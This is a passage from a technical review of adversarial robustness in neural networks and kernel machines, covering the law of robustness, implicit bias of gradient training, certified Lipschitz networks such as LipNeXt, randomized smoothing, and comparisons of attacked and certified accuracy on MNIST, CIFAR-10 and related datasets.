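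with unspecified constants $c$ and $C$. It holds with high probability for all weights at once, provided that $n$ is large enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$. A similar theorem covers Gaussian inputs.

Shmalo counts functions directly instead of counting weights. A ReLU unit switches on along a hyperplane, where the graph of the network has a kink. Rescaling each unit and merging those that share a hyperplane puts the network in the form

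$$f(x) = \langle v, x \rangle + b + \sum_j \alpha_j\, \sigma\big(\langle u_j, x \rangle - t_j\big),$$

where every $u_j$ has length 1 and no two hyperplanes coincide. The cancelling copies that loosened the pairwise and semidefinite bounds disappear in this step.

The remaining kinks cannot cancel. Choose a point on hyperplane $j$ that lies on none of the others, and cross the hyperplane there in the direction $u_j$. Only unit $j$ switches on, so the slope of $f$ jumps by exactly $\alpha_j$. Both the old slope and the new one lie between $-L$ and $L$, so

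$$|\alpha_j| \le 2L.$$

The function $|x| = -x + 2\sigma(x)$ reaches this bound, with $L = 1$ and a coefficient of 2. On the sphere, the bound has an extra factor that depends on $t_j$, but the argument is the same. The argument fails on a circle because each hyperplane meets the circle in at most two points, and the kinks of different units can cancel at those points.

If two units have almost parallel hyperplanes and large coefficients of opposite sign, the function is still steep in the narrow strip between the hyperplanes, where only one of the two units is active. Shmalo inserted such pairs into random networks, with coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000, and the sampled gradients rose to about 10,000.

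A limit on $L$ therefore limits every coefficient in the merged form, however large the original weights were. Similar arguments limit $v$ and $b$. A finite grid then suffices again, with $\ln N$ of order $md$ times a logarithm. Bubeck and Sellke's argument completes the proof. The bound depends only on the number of distinct hyperplanes, so adding redundant units does not lower it.

### A matching network and the open cases

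With about $n$ units, the bound is the best possible up to the logarithm. Shmalo gives each training point its own pair of ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 4 y_i \Big( \sigma\big(\langle x_i, x \rangle - \tfrac34\big) - \sigma\big(\langle x_i, x \rangle - 1\big) \Big).$$

Each pair has nonzero output only in a cap around its training point, where the output goes from 0 at the edge to $y_i$ at the centre. If the inner product of any two training points is at most 1/8 in absolute value, the caps do not overlap and the Lipschitz constant is below 5. On the unit sphere, the second ReLU in each pair is always zero, so $n$ units are enough there.

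With 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions, the largest inner products are about 0.2, so some of these caps would overlap. Bubeck and colleagues used a similar network with narrower caps, $10 y_i\, \sigma(\langle x_i, x \rangle - 0.9)$, which still works here. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 10.

Nobody knows whether much narrower networks can achieve the rate $\sqrt{n/m}$ in general. Bubeck and colleagues constructed ReLU networks in which each unit fits a group of training points, but the Lipschitz constant of these networks grows like $n/m$ times a logarithm. For 60,000 points and 500 units, $n/m$ is 120 and its square root is about 11.

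Smooth activations are another open case. For a small number $\eta$, two smooth units can form the function

$$\frac{\sigma(\langle u, x \rangle + \eta) - \sigma(\langle u, x \rangle)}{\eta},$$

which is close to the derivative of $\sigma$. With the softplus that Hein and Andriushchenko used, its Lipschitz constant is at most 2.5 for every $\eta$, but at $\eta = 0.001$ the output weights are 1,000 and −1,000. A small Lipschitz constant therefore does not limit the coefficients, and the argument about kinks does not apply. The law of Bubeck and Sellke covers softplus networks only if their weights have a limited size.

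For arbitrary Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proved the conjectured rate without a logarithm for a single unit, and similar results for two and three units under conditions on the dimension. Removing the logarithm for ReLU networks in general is also an open problem. Shmalo removed $n$ from inside the logarithm for training sets larger than about $md^2$, but with 500 units and 784 pixels that is more than 300 million images.

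### The law at the size of MNIST

The table applies the formula to random data with the same size and dimension as the MNIST training set, with the unknown constants and $\varepsilon$ set to 1. The first two widths are those used by Raghunathan and colleagues and by Hein and Andriushchenko.

| Hidden units $m$ | $\sqrt{n/m}$ | Divided by $\sqrt{\ln(mnd)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
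| 2,000 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 4,096 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 1.0 | 0.19 |

Quadrupling the width halves the conjectured minimum Lipschitz constant. At a training point where the score is 1, a global Lipschitz constant of 11 certifies a radius of only 0.09. The nearest random points with the opposite label are more than 1.2 away, so a well-placed boundary could be about 0.6 from the training point.

The logarithm removes most of this effect. Two random points with opposite labels are about 1.4 apart and their scores differ by 2, so any function that fits them has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4. The values in the last column are only slightly above this trivial minimum, even for the two narrowest networks.

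The constants could weaken the bound much further. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit constant of $\varepsilon/512$ for functions with limited parameters. Multiplying it by 11 gives a minimum of about 0.02 for 500 units, even before accounting for the logarithm. The law is therefore useful in practice for showing how the minimum changes with width, not for calculating it for a particular network.

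MNIST also differs from the data in the theorems, because its images are not random points on a sphere and images of the same digit resemble one another. Peter extended the law to inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as products of Laplace distributions, but still assumed that smooth functions of the input stay close to their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption for bounded inputs, but its bound loses the factor $d$ under the square root. With 500 units on MNIST, the resulting $\sqrt{n/p}$ is only about 0.4. A second bound in that work holds without a limit on the parameters and grows like $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.01 for MNIST.

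MNIST also differs in its labels, because very few of its digits are ambiguous. If the labels follow a smooth rule, a small network may be able to represent it, and then no lower bound of this kind can hold. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the few per cent of images that good models get wrong as the noise, and replacing the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. A smooth fit would then need roughly $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. They compare this with the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially, whose accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million.

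Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative". It compares a law about training error and Euclidean Lipschitz constants with test accuracy under changes to every pixel. The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, so stopping training early is one way to avoid the limit.

### Training can miss the robust networks

A wide enough network can fit the data smoothly, but training may still produce a steep one. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that discourages large Lipschitz constants. As the width increased from 24 to 384 units, $\sqrt{n/m}$ fell from 2.8 to 0.7, but the measured Lipschitz constant fell only from 5.5 to 4.8. The penalty was indirect and training stopped before reaching its minimum, so better optimisation might have yielded smoother networks.

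For training without a penalty, there is a proof that it can miss them. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied one-hidden-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the logistic or exponential loss, the weights keep growing once the network classifies every training point correctly. Earlier work had shown that their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

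$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases. Training therefore favours a large margin relative to the size of the weights, which for a network can conflict with a large distance to the boundary.

An example of Vardi and colleagues, here with $d = 784$, shows the conflict. There are 784 training points, each with one non-zero coordinate, equal to 28 and in a different position for each point. Half of the points have label 1 and half have label −1. Two networks with one hidden unit per coordinate fit these data exactly, with the labels as output weights:

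| Output of hidden unit $j$ | Bias | Perturbation of a training point |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(x_j/14 - 1)$ | −1 | none shorter than 14 changes the decision |
| $\sigma(x_j/28)$ | 0 | one of length 2.8 turns the score from 1 to −1 |

In the first network, each training point activates one unit and is far from activating any other. In the second, each training point leaves every other unit exactly at its kink, so raising the 392 coordinates that belong to the other class by just 1/7 each activates all of their units. The second network does better on the problem above because it has smaller weights and no biases.

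The theorem covers training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a constant fraction carrying each label. Under these conditions, there is a network whose decisions change only under perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. But gradient flow that reaches a small enough loss converges to a network whose decisions can be changed by perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The same perturbation, with its sign adjusted to the label, changes the decision at every training point for every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width.

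The number of training points has to be small compared with the dimension, at most about $d/3$ even if the points are exactly perpendicular. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found the effect beyond this limit. They trained on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, and a single small perturbation changed the decisions on all the points with close to the smallest margin, which were at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units barely changed the size of this perturbation.

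*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test inputs and much larger training sets. Its data form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, each at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes its decisions. A network with one unit per cluster would also be accurate, and changing its decisions would take a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. Near any input, the output of this second network changes only with movement towards or away from one cluster centre, whereas the trained network's output changes with movement towards or away from any of the $k$ centres.

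The assumptions are restrictive at realistic sizes. In 784 dimensions, they allow only two clusters, even when the centres are exactly perpendicular and the clusters have radius about 1. Both theorems concern the plain classification loss, so they do not apply to training with a Cross-Lipschitz or semidefinite penalty. They explain why, without such a penalty, making a network wider may not make it more robust.

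### Random features

Training a random-feature model adjusts only the output weights, so a model with $N$ features has $N$ trained parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke's expression becomes $\sqrt{nd/N}$. For a dataset the size of MNIST and 50,000 features, this is about 31, compared with 1.1 for a fully trained network of the same width. By this measure, random-feature models need many more units to be smooth than fully trained networks do.

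Theory and experiments seem to disagree about whether adding features helps. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the error of adversarially trained random-feature regression on perturbed test inputs, in the limit where the number of training points, the dimension and the number of features grow in proportion. In this limit, having many more features than training points can increase the error.

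In 2026, Yadav and colleagues found the opposite trend in image classification experiments. More random features consistently made their classifiers more resistant to attack, except for Laplacian features trained with the squared loss. The improvement was stable for Gaussian features but varied widely for Laplacian ones. They attribute part of this variation to the Laplacian kernel's random weights, which are occasionally very large because they come from a heavy-tailed distribution.

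These findings do not directly contradict each other, because Hassani and Javanmard analysed regression with adversarial training, while Yadav and colleagues trained their random-feature classifiers in the ordinary way. As the number of features grows, a random-feature classifier also approaches an ordinary kernel machine, which was already fairly robust in these experiments. The Laplacian results need more caution because PGD greatly overstated the robustness of one Laplacian model. A direct test of the theory would vary the number of features in adversarially trained models.

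A third result suggests that extra features may not be enough to make a model robust. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models remain sensitive to perturbations however many features they have, whereas certain models based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes small weight changes in a wide network, become robust once they have about $nd$ parameters. The law of robustness gives a number of parameters a smooth fit requires, but whether a model of that size is smooth depends on its architecture and training.

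## Comparison with adversarially trained deep networks

In 2018, the network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 11% on MNIST when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The certified one-hidden-layer network of Raghunathan and colleagues had an error bound of 35% when they could change each pixel by up to 0.1. These figures are hard to compare because the first was measured under particular attacks, the second is an upper bound for any attack, and the radii differ by a factor of three.

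### How much of the 2018 gap came from depth

Mądry and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network. Raghunathan and colleagues treated its result as a rough upper limit for their own method, and asked whether their network fell short because it was shallow or because their bound was conservative. An adversarially trained network of the same size as theirs did only slightly better under a PGD attack with perturbation size 0.1, so they concluded that most of the gap came from the difference in depth.

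Later results let us test this argument. The table compares MNIST networks under perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. The figures for the larger networks come from Tjeng and colleagues, Wong and Kolter, and Mao and colleagues.

| Network | Training | Attacked error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 500 units | Semidefinite (SDP) bound | 16% | 35% |
| One hidden layer, 500 units | Against PGD | 11% | no useful bound |
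| One hidden layer, 500 units | Linear-programming (LP) bound | 22% | 26% |
| Two hidden layers, 200 units each | Adversarial | – | 9.7% (exact) |
| Four-layer convolutional | LP bound | – | 5.8% |
| Seven-layer convolutional | Against PGD | 1.0% | unknown |
| Seven-layer convolutional | MTL-IBP | – | 1.6% |

The argument holds for attacked error but not for certified error. Switching from the SDP objective to adversarial training lowers attacked error by 5 points, and switching to a seven-layer convolutional network lowers it by another 10. For certified error, the per-input SDP showed that about 15 of the 35 points came from the loose bound, which is more than the architecture accounts for.

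The architectural part of the difference may also come from convolution rather than depth. The network with two fully connected hidden layers has an exact error of 9.7%, only slightly lower than the 11% with one, whereas all the convolutional networks have much lower errors. The comparison is imperfect because the two fully connected networks differ in width and training. Raghunathan and colleagues trained their adversarial network against changes of up to 0.3 but tested it at 0.1, and training at 0.1 might have given a lower error.

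The LP results are the clearest evidence that architecture affects certified error, because both networks have the same kind of certificate. The certified error was 26% with one hidden layer and 5.8% with four layers and convolutions.

### Attacked accuracy since then

Most comparisons now use CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value. On this test, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack from 71% to 74%. This is still far below the almost 100% that ordinary networks reach on unperturbed images.

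Training took a great deal of computation for such small images. Each training step included a ten-step PGD attack, so it required about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. The best network was trained on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

To find out whether more computation would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked images:

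$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, because the network learns less from poor images.

The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. In a small study in the same paper, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. This forecast extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes today's training methods, so a better algorithm could make it obsolete.

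Adversarial training can achieve respectable robustness with much less computation, but it can then fail without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies methods that spend less computation on the attack during training. Its base method lost its robustness in about half of all runs, and the failure did not show up in the training loss. Such failures are a practical consequence of training on a lower bound on the worst-case loss. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and an 18-layer network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

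Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) had clean accuracies of 82% to 94%, compared with 99.44% for the ordinary reference model. Their accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 were 27% to 64%. Robust models also had substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same architecture, so older or smaller designs do not fully explain the loss.

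### Deep networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

The deep networks that build most directly on Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. They use layers whose constants multiply to 1, whereas the older approach trains a network and then bounds its gradient. The certificate is still a margin divided by a constant, and Brau and colleagues relate that constant to the gradient bound in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem.

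#### Why orthogonal layers give a tight product

For ordinary layers, the product of the layer constants is often far too large. An orthogonal matrix $W$, for which $W^\top W$ is the identity, avoids this. Luo and colleagues give the short proof:

$$\|Wx - Wy\|_2^2 = (x-y)^\top W^\top W (x-y) = \|x-y\|_2^2.$$

The layer preserves every Euclidean distance, so its constant is exactly 1, and any number of such layers still has a constant of 1.

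Activations must not increase distances either. A ReLU meets this condition, but its slope is zero for negative inputs, so a network with many inactive units is flatter than its Lipschitz constant allows, and its certificates are loose. The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, which keeps the network's true sensitivity closer to the bound. LipNeXt, the architecture of Hu and colleagues, uses an activation of this kind.

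If the whole score vector has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. A network with scores of 2.0 and 1.2 for its top two classes has a margin of 0.8 and a certified radius of about 0.57. Doubling the last-layer weights of an ordinary network can double its margin without moving the decision boundary. Fixing the Lipschitz constant prevents this, so training for larger margins has to push the boundary away from the training points.

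#### How LipNeXt reached a billion parameters

Hu and colleagues report that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from being made larger. One obstacle to scaling was keeping the matrices orthogonal. Earlier methods usually computed each orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at every step, which required computationally heavy operations such as matrix inversion.

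LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix directly. It multiplies the current matrix by $\exp(A)$, where $A$ is a small matrix with $A^\top = -A$. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so the product stays orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\theta \\ \theta & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives a rotation by the angle $\theta$. Since the training steps are small, a few terms of the series $I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \dots$ approximate the exponential well.

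The approximation is not exactly orthogonal. With three terms and $\theta = 0.03$, it stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors would accumulate over many steps, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Rounding errors remain, and Murray's counterexamples showed that a strict certificate has to account for them.

Images also require operations that combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. It does not use attention, the core operation of transformers,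 because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound.

LipNeXt achieved the best clean and certified accuracy among Lipschitz-based networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, the models with one to two billion parameters improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points at a Euclidean radius of 1. Earlier work had found that gains from larger models level off quickly, but LipNeXt's performance was still rising with model size, so certified networks had been weak partly because they were small.

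These certificates are for Euclidean perturbations, and they look much weaker when converted to changes in every pixel. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so a Euclidean radius of 1 covers a change of 1/388, or about 0.66/255, to all of them at once. Covering changes of 4/255, a common limit in tests of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, would require a radius of about 6.1. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would require 1.74.

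#### Certificates from noisy votes

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input, is another way to certify deep networks under Euclidean perturbations. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading classes have vote probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, the radius is 0.73. A simpler version gives all the remaining votes to a single rival, which lowers the radius to 0.64.

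Randomized smoothing works with any network, but it has to estimate the class probabilities from samples, so its guarantee has a small probability of failing. Even if all 100,000 sampled predictions agree, the simpler version certifies a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$ when the allowed failure probability is 0.1%.

In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) address the gap between the robustness that smoothing certifies and how well smoothed classifiers resist attacks. Certificates that use the probabilities of the two most likely classes require confidence bounds for every class, and the standard correction splits the permitted risk equally among them, so with 1,000 classes each gets a thousandth. Delattre and colleagues group the unlikely classes together, which leaves fewer bounds to compute and makes them tighter. Loose bounds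 explain only part of the gap, so the team also derives a larger certified radius for networks with a known Lipschitz constant.

### Proof and attack at the same radius

Certified training in the infinity-norm allows a direct comparison with adversarial training. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The last two rows are from Mao and colleagues, who used the same seven-layer architecture for both.

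| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record network of Bartoldson and colleagues | – | 74% | none |
| 18-layer network, cheap adversarial training | – | 50.5% | none |
| Seven-layer network, PGD training | 78.7% | 35.9% | unknown |
| Seven-layer network, MTL-IBP | 54.3% | at least 35.4% | 35.4% |

Almost all of the gap between 74% and 35.4% is a difference between two adversarially trained networks, one of which is much larger and trained on far more images, so the gap does not show that a proof halves the accuracy. With the architecture fixed, certification mainly reduces clean accuracy.

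It is unclear whether certified training would gain as much from scale. The LipNeXt results are encouraging for Euclidean perturbations. In the infinity-norm, interval bounds can become looser as networks get wider and deeper, and verifying every image with branch and bound becomes harder. The gap between the best attacked accuracy and this certified accuracy at 8/255 is almost 39 points, and nobody knows how much of it is unavoidable.

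### Kernel machines against networks under attack

Kernel machines, the other model class that Hein and Andriushchenko certified, have recently attracted renewed interest. In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues compared how kernel machines and networks perform under attack on five image datasets (Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST, QMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) and three tabular datasets. They concluded that kernel machines are inherently more robust.

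The kernel machines had Gaussian or Laplacian kernels and used the squared loss (kernel ridge regression), the hinge loss (support vector machines) or the cross-entropy loss (kernel logistic regression). Yadav and colleagues compared them with fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and a much larger one, WideResNet-28-10. For each model type, they chose the version with the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images. For the main image results, they ran 100 steps of PGD and also APGD, a variant that adapts its step size, and reported the lower accuracy.

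#### Without adversarial training

The table shows accuracy under PGD for models trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Laplacian kernel ridge regression | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 90.3% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | 66.3% | 26.9% | 0.02% |
| KMNIST, none | 92.6% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| KMNIST, 8/255 | 86.7% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
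| KMNIST, 20/255 | 69.5% | 57.6% | 30.7% |
| QMNIST, none | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| QMNIST, 8/255 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| QMNIST, 20/255 | 89.6% | 79.7% | 75.9% |

At radius 8/255, the kernel machine is much more accurate than the WideResNet on Fashion-MNIST. On the two datasets of handwritten characters, the WideResNet is more accurate at 8/255, and the kernel machine only at larger radii. The paper describes kernel machines as consistently more robust than ordinarily trained networks, which is too strong for small perturbations on the handwritten-character datasets. Its broader observation that the accuracy of kernel machines falls more gradually fits all three datasets.

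The methods differ greatly in accuracy on some pairs of classes. For one pair in Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian kernel logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected network at a perturbation size of 20/255.

#### Against adversarially trained networks

The most surprising result comes from KMNIST at 40/255, where one kernel machine beat adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training of its own:

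| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy at 40/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | no | 73.4% |
| LeNet | yes, at 16/255 | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | yes, at 16/255 | 20.1% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | no | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | no | 12.5% |

The 73.4% is specific to one combination of kernel, loss and training procedure. The kernel alone cannot explain it, because the other two machines with Gaussian kernels did worse than both networks. The support vector machine's 16.2% may be too high, since an appendix to the same paper lists 3.9% under PGD at this radius. With a Laplacian kernel, ridge regression and logistic regression reached only about 13%.

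Yadav and colleagues also estimated how far individual images are from the decision boundary by repeating the attack with larger and smaller limits until they found the smallest successful perturbation. Across 423 KMNIST images, the median perturbation needed to fool kernel logistic regression was nearly twice as large as for either adversarially trained network. Kernel logistic regression trained with their approximate adversarial method was the most robust model. These distances are upper bounds, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation.

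#### How far the result carries

The networks were trained against changes of up to 16/255, so the test at 40/255 used changes two and a half times as large. Networks trained for larger changes can do much better. On QMNIST, whose digits come from the same source as those of MNIST, Gaussian kernel logistic regression had an accuracy of 65% at the largest radius the paper tabulates for it, which was no more than 55/255, or about 0.22. The seven-layer network that Mao and colleagues trained against PGD at 0.3 had an accuracy of 93.8% on MNIST when attacked at the same radius. The attacks and test images differ, but a properly trained deep network appears to be much more accurate under attack on handwritten digits.

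Kernel logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than the convolutional networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian kernel version reached 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for the WideResNet. The adversarially trained version reached 88.4% on KMNIST, ten points below the WideResNet. However, ordinary kernel logistic regression trained in about 30 seconds, while adversarial training took 12 minutes for LeNet and 15 for the fully connected network.

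Weak attacks may also have made the kernel machines look more robust than they are. Yadav and colleagues used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, whereas the 74% record on CIFAR-10 was measured against all four. In their check for hidden gradients, SPSA was weaker than PGD against Gaussian kernel logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, which suggests that hidden gradients were not a problem there. But the paper's tables do not include this check for KMNIST, the dataset on which the 73.4% was measured.

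For the Laplacian random-feature model, PGD overstated robustness even more at 20/255 than at 8/255. The model's accuracy on KMNIST was 81% under PGD and 8.6% under SPSA, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. PGD did not overstate robustness for Gaussian random features.

The advantage shrinks on photographs. On SVHN, Laplacian kernel ridge regression was about as robust as a fully connected network. The best model was a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that learns which input directions matter, but its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 21.3% under perturbations of size 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the study covered only five two-class problems. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them by up to 4 points, but LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under Euclidean perturbations and more robust in the infinity-norm. The study has no ten-class result to compare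 with the 74% record.

None of these results comes with a certificate, and the bounds for Gaussian kernels are unlikely to provide one. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a certificate that covers changes of 40/255 to all 784 pixels needs a Euclidean radius of 4.4. The widest kernel that Yadav and colleagues tried for logistic regression had a length scale of 4. At that length scale, the angle-based certificate would require a margin of at least 84% of the function's RKHS norm, and at a length scale of 2 it would require more than 99%. A function that fits tens of thousands of images is unlikely to have a margin that large. Existing results therefore show only that the true robustness at 40/255 is between almost nothing and 73.4%.

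### A modest proof or a strong attack record

Hu and colleagues argue for proofs because a network that passes current tests may fail against future attacks. This has happened to earlier defences, and the random-feature model above also looked excellent until a different kind of attack reduced its accuracy to chance. A certificate also applies to a single prediction. A system can compute it for a new input without knowing the true class, and send inputs with a small certified radius to a person. An attacked accuracy of 74% describes a test set and does not prove that any particular prediction is stable.

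One reason to trust accuracy measured under attack is that PGD-based adversarial training has held up well. Bartoldson and colleagues note that AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy by only about one point compared with 40 steps of PGD. For small adversarially trained networks, exact verification and the per-input SDP also confirmed much of the robustness that attacks had suggested. The CIFAR-10 network certified at 35.4% would be the safer choice on average only if some unknown attack cut the record network's accuracy by more than half. That seems unlikely on this evidence, although the verified networks were far smaller than the record one.

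The choice between certified and adversarial training depends on how much harm a failure would do. For a photo-sorting program, 24 points of clean accuracy is a lot to give up for a proof that covers about a third of the images. If an adversary can try many attacks in private and needs only one to succeed, only the certified accuracy is sure to hold. On MNIST at small radii, certified training now reduces accuracy very little, so there is almost no trade-off.

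Both kinds of evidence cover only perturbations inside the norm ball. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along its edges from black to white, which puts the new image far outside a ball of radius 0.1 or 0.3. Yadav and colleagues list attacks that bend or recolour images as an untested threat to their kernel machines.

A perturbation ball can also contain inputs whose correct class has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels. One picture of a horse had changed enough for people to disagree with the label. A certificate for the whole ball would guarantee that the classifier still labels it a horse, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

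For tabular data, a norm ball contains records that cannot exist, such as ones with contradictory values. Yadav and colleagues therefore used an attack that repairs such records before testing them. At the attack's smallest budget, kernel ridge regression had an accuracy of 31% on a dataset of phishing websites, compared with 42% for a fully connected network and 64% for a recursive feature machine. On census data, the network had the highest accuracy at 64%, followed by kernel ridge regression at 51% and the recursive feature machine at 38%.
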